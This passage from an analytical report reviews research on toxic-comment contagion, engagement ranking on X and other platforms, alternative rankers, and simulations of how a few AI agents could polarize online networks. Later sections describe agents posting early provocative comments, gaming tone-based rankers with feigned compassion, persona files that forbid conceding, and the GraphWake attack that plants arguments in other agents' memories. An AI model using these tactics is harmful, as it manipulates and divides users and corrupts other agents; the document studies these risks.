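The second explanation seems more likely to me than a change in people's standards, because a survey at the end found no significant difference in how toxic the two groups considered seven sample posts. Only about half the participants answered it, though, so it could have missed a modest change. If people turn hostile mainly by replying, a deliberate insult would mostly affect the thread where it appears.

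### Two trials on Nextdoor

In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) ran much larger tests and found no such effect. They worked with Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours whose members join under their real names and addresses. Each of their two trials compared 50,000 members whose feeds Nextdoor filtered with 50,000 whose feeds it did not filter.

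In Nextdoor's first trial, in 2022, the filter hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would probably remove it. Many people had read the comment by then, so views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor scored posts and comments with Perspective almost as soon as people wrote them and hid from the newsfeed anything that scored 0.70 or above. Views of offensive posts fell by 95% and views of offensive comments by about 70%.

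| | Facebook, Twitter and YouTube | Nextdoor, first trial | Nextdoor, second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 742 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of filtering studied | 6 weeks | 30 days | 60 days |
| What people saw | Average toxicity down 73% | Offensive comments down 12% | Offensive posts down 95%, offensive comments down about 70% |
| What people wrote | Average toxicity down 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter | No significant change | No significant change |

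Neither trial significantly reduced how many offensive posts or comments members wrote, how often they visited the site or how much they read. Grüning and Katsaros conclude that quietly hiding offensive content doesn't change how people behave. They argue that a weak filter can't explain this, because the result was the same after a 12% cut and a 95% cut.

### Why the results may differ

The 95% cut applied to content that Nextdoor members rarely saw. During the second trial, members with unfiltered feeds viewed an average of 148 posts, of which 0.085 were offensive, or about one in 1,750. Offensive comments were more common, at about one in 400. Counting posts and comments together, the filter removed roughly one in every thousand items that a member would have seen, while the browser extension removed 66 in every thousand. The average toxicity of the comments that people read fell by 4.8%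 with the filter and 2.6% without it, and there was no significant difference for posts. These changes were small compared with the 73% drop in the other experiment, and Nextdoor members had almost the same reading experience as before.

The platform and the cut-off each explain part of that gap. Neighbours who know each other's addresses probably write fewer insults than strangers on Twitter. But Nextdoor also took no action on comments scoring below 0.70, including much ordinary rudeness that a cut-off of 0.3 would have caught. The two classifiers differ, so the cut-offs are not exactly comparable.

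The studies also measured different things. The browser experiment averaged the toxicity of everything a person wrote, so a shift from sarcastic to blunt would lower the average. Grüning and Katsaros counted offensive items, which in the second trial meant those that scored at least 0.60. A member who had never written anything that scored that high could become slightly more civil without changing the count.

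Those counts were so low that even 100,000 people may have been too few to detect an effect. In the second trial, members wrote an average of 0.002 offensive comments each, or one for every 500 people. The researchers calculate that their design could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. The standard deviation for this measure was about 0.05, so the smallest reliably detectable change was about 0.001 comments per member, or half of all the offensive comments. A reduction of 25% or 30%, as in the browser experiment, could easily have gone unnoticed.

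Grüning and Katsaros also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent instead of just failing to find one. It favoured no effect on nearly every outcome. But they ran it on samples of 1,000 people to save computing time, and it also favoured no effect on views of offensive comments, which the filter had cut by 70%. The analysis therefore does little to rule out a smaller change in behaviour.

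The browser experiment was small, and its participants were heavy desktop users who had chosen to install an extension. Its estimates are also imprecise. On Twitter, the data are compatible with a fall in toxicity of about 10% to 40%, and the Facebook result only just reached statistical significance. Small studies that find an effect often overestimate it. A fall of a quarter or more would also be surprisingly large, given that the extension hid only a small share of what people read.

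Real names may have made a difference too. People who have to face a neighbour in person have more reason to ignore an insult than pseudonymous Twitter users do. None of the studies varied whether people used their real names, so this is a guess. Facebook also expects people to use their own names, yet the extension reduced toxicity there by about as much as on Twitter.

The best explanation for the different results seems to be that the filters removed different amounts of hostility, which would matter even if people on all these sites reacted to insults the same way. If so, the Nextdoor trials are good evidence that removing rare, extreme posts does little to change the average member's behaviour, but much weaker evidence against contagion where hostile comments are common.

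### When an agent posts the first insult

None of these studies used an AI agent. The quiz experiment came closest. The researchers planted short comments under invented usernames, and participants had no reason to think that anyone but other readers had written them. An AI agent could post similar comments, and if people thought a person had written them, there is no obvious reason they would react differently to the same words.

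An agent could also comment early in a thread, when the CNN results suggest that comments most influence the rest of the discussion. On Moltbook, the typical post drew its first comment in less than a minute. A person who wanted to post an early hostile comment in every new thread on the bakers' forum would have to watch the site all day, whereas an agent could be scheduled to check it frequently.

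The size of the effect is much harder to predict. The 12-point rise in the easy-quiz group came from three trolling comments on a political article, and participants had to write a comment of their own. A single hostile comment about sourdough, which readers are free to ignore, might do far less. The results of the hiding experiments can't simply be reversed to estimate one agent's effect, because those experiments removed hostile posts by many people across whole feeds. One agent on a large platform would barely change what the average user reads, so its effect there might be too small to detect, as in the Nextdoor trials. On a small forum, though, three comments could be most of what a visitor sees under a new post.

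It also matters whether people know they are dealing with an agent. They might shrug off an insult from software because they have no reputation to defend against it. Or they might feel free to reply more cruelly, as the commenter who dismissed Ember's sympathy as "slop" perhaps did, and other people would then read that reply. Researchers could test this by repeating the quiz experiment with the same opening comments, telling some participants that a person wrote the comments and others that an AI agent did, and giving everyone the option to leave without commenting.

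## How feed ranking lifts hostile posts, and what happens when it is changed

The software that orders people's feeds largely determines how many of them see an AI agent's insult. Most large platforms use engagement ranking, which puts a post near the top if the user seems likely to click, reply, share or keep watching. The formulas X has published count an angry reply the same as a friendly one, so a post can rise because it makes people angry.

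### How a feed scores a post

For each post it might show, the ranking software predicts the chance that this particular viewer will take each of several actions. It multiplies each chance by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

When Twitter, now X, published its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute described this sum as the core of the system. The code X released in August 2026 works the same way with about sixty predictions, according to JOPR's guide to it, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

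Suppose a baker posts a photograph of a loaf, and an agent posts that sourdough is a hobby for people without friends. In this invented example, the software predicts that a viewer has a 5% chance of liking the photograph and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, compared with 3% and 2% for the insult. X currently gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5. With those weights, the photograph scores 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05 and the insult scores 0.015 + 0.10 = 0.115, so the insult ranks higher.

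Replies counted for even more in 2023, when their weight was 13.5, according to Social Media Today. At that weight, the insult would have scored about three times as much as the loaf. A reply that the post's author then responded to had a weight of 75. This favoured accounts that answer everybody, which an agent can easily do.

The formula also subtracts points for predicted mutes, blocks and reports. X's weight for a report is −234. JOPR explains that this weight applies to the predicted chance of a report, not to reports already made, so some people were wrong to claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Still, in the bakery example, the insult would lose its whole lead if the viewer's predicted chance of reporting it were just 1 in 3,600 higher than their chance of reporting the loaf. The formula therefore favours only those hostile posts that people argue with but don't report, so sneering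 posts should rank higher than posts containing slurs.

### Reach without followers

An agent with no followers can still reach people, because X fills its main feed partly with posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. The software gathers a few thousand candidate posts for each request and shows 35 of them. It multiplies a stranger's score by 0.75, which would cut the insult's score from 0.115 to 0.086. That is still higher than the loaf's score of 0.05, even if the viewer follows the baker. To help small accounts get noticed, X can also move one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed.

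Other rules work against such an agent. X applies 26 extra checks to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, including a spam filter set to catch more spam even though this causes more false alarms. X also reduces the score of each further post by the same author, to 62.5% for the second and eventually to 25%, so one account can't easily fill a feed.

Replying to an agent's post to explain why it is wrong may help the agent, because the reply gives the ranking software new evidence that this person replies to posts like that one. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that this creates a feedback loop. They asked 715 American users about their values in late 2024 and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts on their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match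 their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that X's ranking promoted tended slightly to conflict with them (−0.15). People's likes and reposts also matched their values, but their replies hardly did.

The evidence about replies is thin. They made up 6.8% of the actions people took, and only 961 actions had value labels, so the result may be based on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the loop causally.

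X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, nevertheless confirmed much of the account. He told users that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to rage bait and that angry replies had caused people to see more of it, as 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports. In July 2026 X increased the reply weight for posts by friends, meaning people who follow each other. Bier called this a 15-fold boost, but the code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which makes it fourfold. The change would reverse the order in the bakery example:

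| Post | Score with X's weights |
|---|---|
| Loaf, by a baker the viewer follows | 0.050 |
| Insult, by an agent the viewer doesn't follow | 0.086 |
| Loaf, by a baker who also follows the viewer | 0.125 |

Bier said that the change reduced rage bait by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data. The change does not help a viewer whose friends rarely post, and an agent that persuades people to follow it back would presumably get the same bonus as a friend.

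### What engagement ranking amplified

Arithmetic can show that a ranking formula could favour hostile posts, but not how often it does. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured this on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

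The ranked tweets were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan than the chronological ones and expressed more animosity towards the other political side by the same amount. If such ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be more hostile than about 59% of the chronological ones. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and 0.75 among political ones. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side by 0.17 standard deviations. GPT-4's labels for the same tweets gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the participants' own politics influenced the ratings.

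Participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall (0.06 standard deviations), but they rated the political ones lower (−0.18). Earlier tests inside Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the tweets that keep people reading evidently differ from the ones they say they want.

The audit covered one point in time, and X has since changed its ranking weights. Only the ranked feed could include posts from accounts users didn't follow, so some of its difference from the chronological feed may come from who wrote the tweets rather than how Twitter ordered them.

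*Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026) describes a later experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. After the election, people with an engagement-ranked feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with a chronological one, and they overestimated how much their network disliked the other side. Hardly any participants liked or answered the toxic posts. A small group's reactions can apparently determine what everybody else sees, so an agent may need to provoke only a few people.

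*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement and personalizing the ranking together made audiences more polarized.

#### Two other ways to order the same posts

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what people said they wanted. They picked the ten tweets that each participant most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that the person had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed. However, with only about twenty tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil posts from opponents to include.

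Brady's team instead reduced the visibility of the accounts that engagement ranking amplifies most, whatever they wrote. People with this feed saw fewer toxic posts than people with the engagement-ranked one, and they said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The method would appeal to a platform that doesn't want to judge content, but it seems less suited to stopping an operator who spreads the same hostility over a hundred accounts that each get little engagement.

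### Random posts in India

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) measured the effect of ranking by replacing it with random posts for some users of an Indian platform that resembles TikTok, which Kalra calls TipTop to conceal its identity. Of the platform's roughly 200 million users, two million chosen at random got random posts, and another six million kept the usual ranking. Kalra focused on hostility towards minorities, especially Muslims, and counted posts as toxic if the platform classed them as political and Perspective API rated them toxic.

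Over a month, people with random feeds viewed 27% fewer toxic posts, but they also spent 35% less time on the platform. Users with the usual ranking saw 247 posts, of which 19 (7.7%) were toxic. The reported reductions imply that the random group saw about 212 posts, of which 14 (6.5%) were toxic. Roughly half of the drop in toxic views therefore came from a less toxic feed, and the rest came from people viewing fewer posts.

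The effect also differed greatly between users. People who had previously seen the most toxic posts saw 49% fewer, down from 38 a month. For those who had seen the fewest, the number rose from 10 to 13. The ranking had been showing hostile posts to people who liked them and keeping them from many who didn't. Without it, a provocative agent would lose its advantage with the first group, but the second group would see more of the agent's posts.

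People shared 20% fewer toxic posts, a smaller drop than in the number they viewed, and the chance that they would share a toxic post they saw rose by 18%. Kalra interprets this as people seeking out posts that match their tastes even when the platform doesn't offer them. The higher sharing rate needn't mean that anyone became more hostile. Someone who keeps forwarding one toxic post a day to a family group will share a larger proportion of the toxic posts they see if they see half as many.

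A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the groups, and was precise enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points. The people whose feeds had changed most reported spending more time on other apps. Few companies would make a change that lost them a third of their users' time, and some of the hostility would presumably move elsewhere with the users.

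### Switching ranking off on Facebook, Instagram and X

Experiments on Meta's platforms are the main reason to doubt that ranking makes people more polarized. Around the 2020 US election, academic researchers working with the company ran separate studies in which they put some Facebook and Instagram users' feeds in chronological order, removed reshared posts, showed less from like-minded sources or took out political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results as robust null effects on polarization and other political attitudes.

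One explanation is that these changes did not specifically target hostile posts. A chronological feed still contains any hostile posts from accounts the user follows, and a like-minded source can be civil. Another is that exposure to ranked feeds had already shaped people's views before the experiments began. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that the Meta studies couldn't establish whether this had happened.

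*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this second explanation. In 2023, the researchers assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one made them more active and their policy views more conservative, but switching people the other way didn't reverse the shift. The University of St.Gallen explains that people had followed new accounts while using the ranked feed and kept following them after it was turned off.

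However, neither switch changed affective polarization. Lasting follow lists may explain why the Meta experiments found no change in opinions, but they are a weaker explanation for why feelings didn't change. Another possible explanation is that a few weeks of a different feed have little effect on how people feel about a party they have disliked for years.

### Moving hostile posts down

Moving only the hostile posts is a more precise test than switching the whole feed to chronological order. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test, run on X for ten days in summer 2024. The paper is the first version of the reranking study that shifted people's thermometer ratings of the other party.

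The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of the average feed. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others, while two comparison groups kept their ordinary feeds.

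People who saw 91% fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, while those who saw 23% more became 2.48 degrees cooler. The two changes are about the same size, although the extension moved an average of 85 posts a day down for the first group and added only 11 a day for the second. Adding a hostile post may therefore have a larger effect than moving one down, which would be worrying where agents can produce such posts cheaply. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure, since the true changes could plausibly have been as small as 0.2 degrees or as large as 4 or 5.

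In surveys inside the feed, people also reported feeling about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad, on a 100-point scale, when they saw fewer hostile posts. Both emotions rose by similar amounts when they saw more. These differences had disappeared by the final survey, so they were probably brief reactions.

Neither change significantly affected how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Some hostile posts may therefore rank higher because they are political rather than because they are hostile, and an agent that insults people about nonpolitical topics wouldn't get that benefit.

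### How software scores bridging

A platform that moves hostile posts down has to decide what to show in their place. One proposal, called bridging, is to rank posts higher when people on opposing sides both value them. A platform can't ask both sides about every post before showing it, so its software has to estimate how each side would respond.

The simplest estimate comes from the language of the post. Perspective API, best known for its toxicity scores, also has experimental classifiers for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. A ranker can average them, and it can also subtract the average for unwanted qualities such as insult, moral outrage and attacks on identity:

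bridging score = average of the positive qualities − average of the negative qualities

In an example with invented numbers, a post that scores 0.6 for compassion, 0.4 for curiosity and 0.8 for reasoning has a positive average of 0.6. If its negative qualities average 0.1, subtracting that gives a final score of 0.5. An angrier post with the same positive average but a negative average of 0.4 scores 0.2 and appears lower in the feed.

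This method measures tone and only assumes that both sides will value posts that score well. A compassionate story about a family harmed by one party's policies could score well but please only the other party. The other main method, which is closer to the definition, uses a language model to judge whether an average Democrat and an average Republican would each find the post "valuable, interesting, and engaging".

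Agents could probably manipulate both methods. Language models are good at sounding compassionate, so an agent could write provocative posts in a tone that a tone-based ranker rewards. For example, a provocative post worded as concern for parents who feed their children supermarket bread might rank highly. The judging model could catch some of these posts, though language models have missed sarcasm and false concern before.

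### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues tested both methods and two other ideas in the first experiment to compare several alternative rankings directly on more than one platform. They invited researchers to propose new rankers, chose three of the entries with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. The experiment included 9,386 Americans and ran from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of everyone outside a control group. The reported changes are in standard deviations of an index that combines thermometer ratings with comfort about having friends from the other party.

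| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved posts with bridging language up | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insulting and outraged posts down | −0.042 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties would probably value | Not significant |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
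| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

All five estimates were in the direction of less polarization, with a combined reduction of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they became warmer towards the other party and partly because they became cooler towards their own.

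These results are weaker support for bridging than they might seem. Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to the definition of bridging, had no significant effect of its own. Upranking bridging language had a significant effect only when the ranker also moved toxic posts down. The difference between the language-based rankers with and without that step could be due to chance, but the simplest interpretation is that moving toxic posts down caused at least part of the effect. Add News reduced polarization without targeting bridging language or toxicity.

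#### Time spent and other outcomes

People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The increase on X suggests that its existing ranking wasn't holding people's attention as well as it could. Diverse Approval was again an exception, since people who had it spent less time on X. The differences in time are small compared with Kalra's 35%, so a platform could probably adopt these rankers without losing much use.

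Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds, accounted for most of the decline. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Polarization was one of ten primary outcomes, so a result that passes the usual 5% threshold is only moderate evidence on its own. It is more convincing because all five rankers changed polarization in the same direction and because Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect with a different method.

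### Small effects on a whole network

An average change of 1.5 degrees would be hard to notice in any one person. It is smaller than the 5.4-degree average that Stray and colleagues cite from a review of other attempts to reduce polarization. But most of those attempts were single encounters, and the reviewers doubted that the effects would last or that anyone could offer such encounters to millions of people. A platform, by contrast, can apply a new ranking to every user at once and leave it on.

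Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform made the change itself. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Participants' friends still had their ordinary feeds, so they kept passing on what they saw there. Politicians, journalists and other popular accounts also had no reason to change their posts for a few thousand people in an experiment. If hostile posts stopped reaching large audiences, some of them would probably write fewer.

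The last argument could also work in reverse. Once a ranking applies to everyone, people and agents have a reason to learn how to beat it. A compassion score might be informative while nobody is writing posts to raise it, but nearly useless a year later. People who dislike the new feed might also leave for another platform, as some heavy viewers of toxic posts seem to have done in India. The experiment can't show how these effects would balance out.

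The Meta results make a very large benefit seem less likely, although those experiments also changed only some people's feeds. An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is close to zero, so the two sets of experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. X's change to its reply weight is the closest to a network-wide test. Bier's tenfold reduction looks far larger than anything in the experiments because he was referring to how much rage bait people saw, not how they felt about each other. The browser extension of Piccardi and colleagues also removed about nine tenths of the hostile posts it targeted, which moved people's feelings by only 2 degrees.

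### Six changes to a simulated platform

A simulation is cheap to run, and it can change the feed for every user at once, which no outside researcher can do on a real platform. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) recommends using language-model agents to compare several ideas before testing them on people.

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a simulated platform with 500 users, each with a persona based on a respondent to a US election survey. GPT-4o mini controlled what the users posted, reposted and followed over 10,000 steps. Each user's timeline had five posts from accounts they followed and five from other accounts, which the platform chose by repost count.

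Even this simple design reproduced familiar problems. About 92% of follows were between users in the same political group, according to the study's index of cross-party links. A tenth of the users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan users also attracted slightly more followers, though the correlation was only 0.11 and was close to zero in one of the five runs.

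The researchers then tried six changes:

- **Chronological order** for the posts from other accounts spread attention much more evenly. The most popular user had an average of 56 followers, down from 203. But the link between partisanship and popularity became stronger.
- **Showing less of the most reposted content** also reduced inequality, by a smaller amount, and had no measurable effect on the other two problems.
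- **Showing more posts from the other party** changed very little, because users continued to engage with their own side.
- **Ranking by bridging language** was the only change that clearly weakened the link between partisanship and popularity. It lowered the share of follows within the same group to about 87%, but concentrated attention on a narrow set of high-scoring posts.
- **Hiding follower and repost counts** made users follow and repost a little more and left the three problems largely as they were.
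- **Hiding biographies** when users decided whom to follow also made little difference.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come from the way reposts and follows reinforce each other, in which case changing the feed alone can't remove them. They suggest that chronological order backfired because extreme posts stand out more in a neutral feed. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

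They also treat their results as upper limits on what the changes could achieve in practice, because they made each change more extreme than a company would. This seems too strong, because the four changes applied only to the five posts from accounts that the user didn't follow, so half of every timeline stayed the same. A platform that reordered the whole feed might achieve more.

Simulated users may also be more partisan than the people they represent. The model saw biographies when it decided whom to follow, and Nudo and colleagues found that models exaggerate the most distinctive features of the people they imitate. Two other models gave the same general pattern, but they could exaggerate in the same way. The simulation also measured who gained attention, not how hostile the posts were or how users felt about the other party. Its disappointing results therefore don't contradict the small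 improvements that Stray and colleagues found among real people.

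## How a few agents can deepen division in a network

Users on Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform sorted themselves into two camps even though none of them was trying to cause trouble. An operator could add a few agents to widen such a split. Researchers can't reasonably test this by trying to divide a real community, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and from simulations in which language models act as the users.

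### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Much of the mathematical work uses a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. It gives each person a fixed opinion, which stays private, and an expressed opinion, which their contacts can see. In each round, people average their own fixed opinion with what their contacts last expressed, and stronger ties count for more:

expressed opinion = (own fixed opinion + sum of tie weight × contact's expressed opinion) ÷ (1 + sum of tie weights)

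After enough rounds the expressed opinions settle. Researchers then measure division in two ways:

- polarization = the sum, over all people, of (expressed opinion − average expressed opinion)²
- disagreement = the sum, over all ties, of tie weight × (gap between the two expressed opinions)²

Two camps that never talk to each other can be highly polarized without any disagreement in this sense, because no ties connect them. Neither the polarization measure nor the disagreement measure captures affective polarization, which is about feelings rather than opinions.

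Suppose four members of the bakers' forum, A, B, C and D, differ slightly over whether bread machines are cheating. Opinions are scored from −1 (a firm no) to 1 (a firm yes). The members are connected in a line, in that order, by ties of weight 1, so A and D have one contact each, while B and C have two. An attacker then pushes A and D to the extremes and leaves B and C alone.

| | A | B | C | D | Polarization | Disagreement |
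|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opinions before | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |
| Expressed opinions before | −0.143 | −0.086 | 0.086 | 0.143 | 0.056 | 0.036 |
| Fixed opinions after | −1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | | |
| Expressed opinions after | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Averaging confirms the new numbers. A averages −1 with B's −0.2 and gets −0.6. B averages −0.2 with A's −0.6 and C's 0.2 and gets −0.2.

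Polarization rises about fourteenfold, and B and C end up more than twice as far apart as before, although the attacker didn't change their fixed opinions. But A and D, the two people the attacker did change, account for 0.72 of the final polarization of 0.80, so the effect on everyone else is much smaller. The same problem affects some of the simulations with language models.

### Attackers who know only who is connected to whom

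Knowing everyone's opinions would help an attacker choose targets, but opinions are hard to find out, while follower lists are often public. *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model* (Tu, Neumann and Gionis, 2023) examines how much damage an attacker could do knowing only the network's structure.

They proved that if opinions start close together, and some milder conditions hold, such an attacker can always achieve at least a constant fraction of what one who also knows the opinions could. That guaranteed fraction is at best a quarter, but the two attackers' results were much closer in experiments. The researchers used networks of politically active Twitter accounts and their followers, estimated each account's opinion from the politicians it followed, and moved the opinions of 1% of the accounts to one extreme. The table gives the change in disagreement.

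| Accounts in the network | Attacker knows opinions and network | Attacker knows only the network | Best-connected accounts | Random accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,999 | +24% | +22% | −1% | +8% |
| 3,999 | +7% | +5% | −1% | 0% |
| 4,999 | +334% | +315% | −3% | +52% |
| 21,999 | +86% | +84% | −2% | +22% |

Not knowing the opinions reduced the attacker's effect by a factor of 1.4 at most, and usually by far less. For polarization, the largest reduction was a factor of about 1.45.

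The 334% rise is less alarming than it looks, because that network had so little disagreement to begin with that a small addition was a large percentage increase. Measured per tie, the attack added more disagreement to the network of 1,999 accounts, where the rise was only 24%.

Choosing the best-connected accounts did nothing, or slightly reduced disagreement. The line of four bakers suggests why. If the attacker had pushed B and C to the extremes instead of A and D, polarization would have reached only 0.33. In this model, people with many contacts are quickly talked out of extreme views because they give their own fixed opinion little weight. That weight is half for someone with one contact, a third for someone with two, and about 1% for someone with a hundred.

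That is hard to believe of real celebrities. Ties in the model run both ways, so an account with a million followers is influenced by all of them. The result is poor evidence that an agent with a large audience would be harmless. Tu and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers may not be able to change people's opinions as completely as in the model. An agent can only post messages, which may not persuade anyone.

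#### If people move away from views they dislike

The Friedkin–Johnsen model also assumes that contact always draws people's opinions closer together. *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2025) used a rule under which contact can drive them apart. Each simulated user has a tolerance for disagreement. Users move towards a message if its distance from their own opinion is within that tolerance, and away from it if the distance is greater. With a tolerance of 1, for instance, a user whose opinion is 0.5 moves towards a message at 0 but away from one at −0.9.

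Under this rule, opinions in networks with extreme influencers became most extreme when the two camps were moderately mixed. Complete separation protected people because they never saw the messages that would have repelled them. Having the platform introduce moderate users to each other helped when there were three to six extreme influencers on each side, but with seven or more it mostly delayed the split.

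So the two models lead to different conclusions about whether connecting the camps reduces division or adds to it. The answer depends on how people react to a view they can't stand, which can't be determined from either model.

### A handful of manipulators

Both models represent a post as a number. Language models can write posts and react to them, so researchers can also study wording and persuasion. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, June 2026) used language models to test what an attacker could do with only two, four or six accounts.

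Every simulated user had an opinion between −1 and 1, a level of stubbornness and a level of activity. At each step, the software picked one user, choosing active users more often, and a language model wrote a post expressing that user's opinion. The user's followers read the post and reported their new opinions. The researchers mostly used GPT-4.1 mini. They took the networks from Twitter and Reddit and averaged ten runs of each condition.

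The manipulators started at whichever extreme they leaned towards, and they were more active and harder to persuade than ordinary users. Polarization rose faster and further as their number grew from two to six. They increased it most when they were spread across different communities and never changed their opinions. Manipulators that could still be persuaded often moved back from the extremes, and so did the rest of the network. The pattern was similar with GPT-4o mini and a DeepSeek model, and on topics from online learning to universal basic income, though the size of the effect varied.

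An AI agent is well suited to the more damaging role because its operator can schedule frequent posts and write a persona file that forbids the agent to concede anything. The line "Don't stand down" in Rathbun's persona file came close to such a ban.

#### Partial repair

The researchers then tried to undo the damage. Some remedies had certain users post neutral content or oppose the prevailing view around them. Others changed the platform for everyone by showing neutral posts or older posts from elsewhere in the network, adding ties between strangers, making quieter users post more, or having readers ignore half the posts by users with strong opinions.

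Most of these countermeasures reduced polarization, but generally none brought it back to its level without manipulators. Getting everyone to post more worked especially well because the manipulators no longer dominated the conversation. In a badly polarized network, users who took the opposite side generally helped more than neutral ones. When there were no manipulators, however, these users could increase polarization by bringing extreme views to people who had not been seeing them.

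Polarization fails to return to its starting level partly because the measure includes the manipulators, and the most damaging ones hold opinions fixed at −1 or 1. In a network of 500 people, six such accounts split evenly between the extremes would by themselves add about 0.012 to the variance of opinions. Even if a remedy returned every other user to their original opinion, measured polarization would still be above its starting level. A fairer test would leave the manipulators out of the measure.

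Defenders on the simulated platform also had two advantages that real moderators lack. Their remedies worked without delay, and the attackers never changed tactics in response.

A smaller simulation also suggests that forcefully opposing an attacker can deepen a split, at least temporarily. In *Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation* (Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim, 2025), one language model spread conspiracy theories to 50 simulated people while another debunked them. When the debunker used its strongest messages in the first 20 rounds, it won over slightly more than half the network, but polarization rose sharply before easing. The update rule printed in the paper moves people who roughly agree further apart, the reverse of the usual rule. This may be a misprint, but if the simulation used that rule, the rule alone could explain much of the rise in polarization.

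### GraphWake and the agents nobody targeted

*GraphWake* (Bu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating an attack's targets from everyone else. Its simulated users represented AI agents rather than people. The study recreated eight Moltbook discussions about consciousness and emergence, each with 30 to 50 agents, using the personas and histories of the original participants.

The attacker gave a tenth of the agents arguments for views they already held. The targeted agents saved these arguments in memory, much as agents in an earlier experiment saved summaries that carried hostility into later replies. Neutral-looking discussion posts then led the targeted agents to repeat the arguments in public, where other agents read them. The attacker never had access to any agent's persona file, and every agent still saw roughly equal numbers of posts for each position.

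After five rounds, the average variance of opinions was 0.146, compared with 0.098 without the attack. Supporters and opponents also separated further. An index of this separation, which is highest when the two camps are equal in size and far apart, rose from 0.130 to 0.213, out of a maximum of 0.5. Both measures went up in 44 of the 48 combinations of discussion, memory system and language model.

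Bu and colleagues conclude that most of the increase came from agents the attacker had not targeted. In support of this, the untargeted agents' own opinions moved outside the range seen without an attack. One of the paper's arguments, that the curve for the whole community closely followed the curve for untargeted agents, is weaker because those agents made up 90% of the community, so the two curves were bound to be similar.

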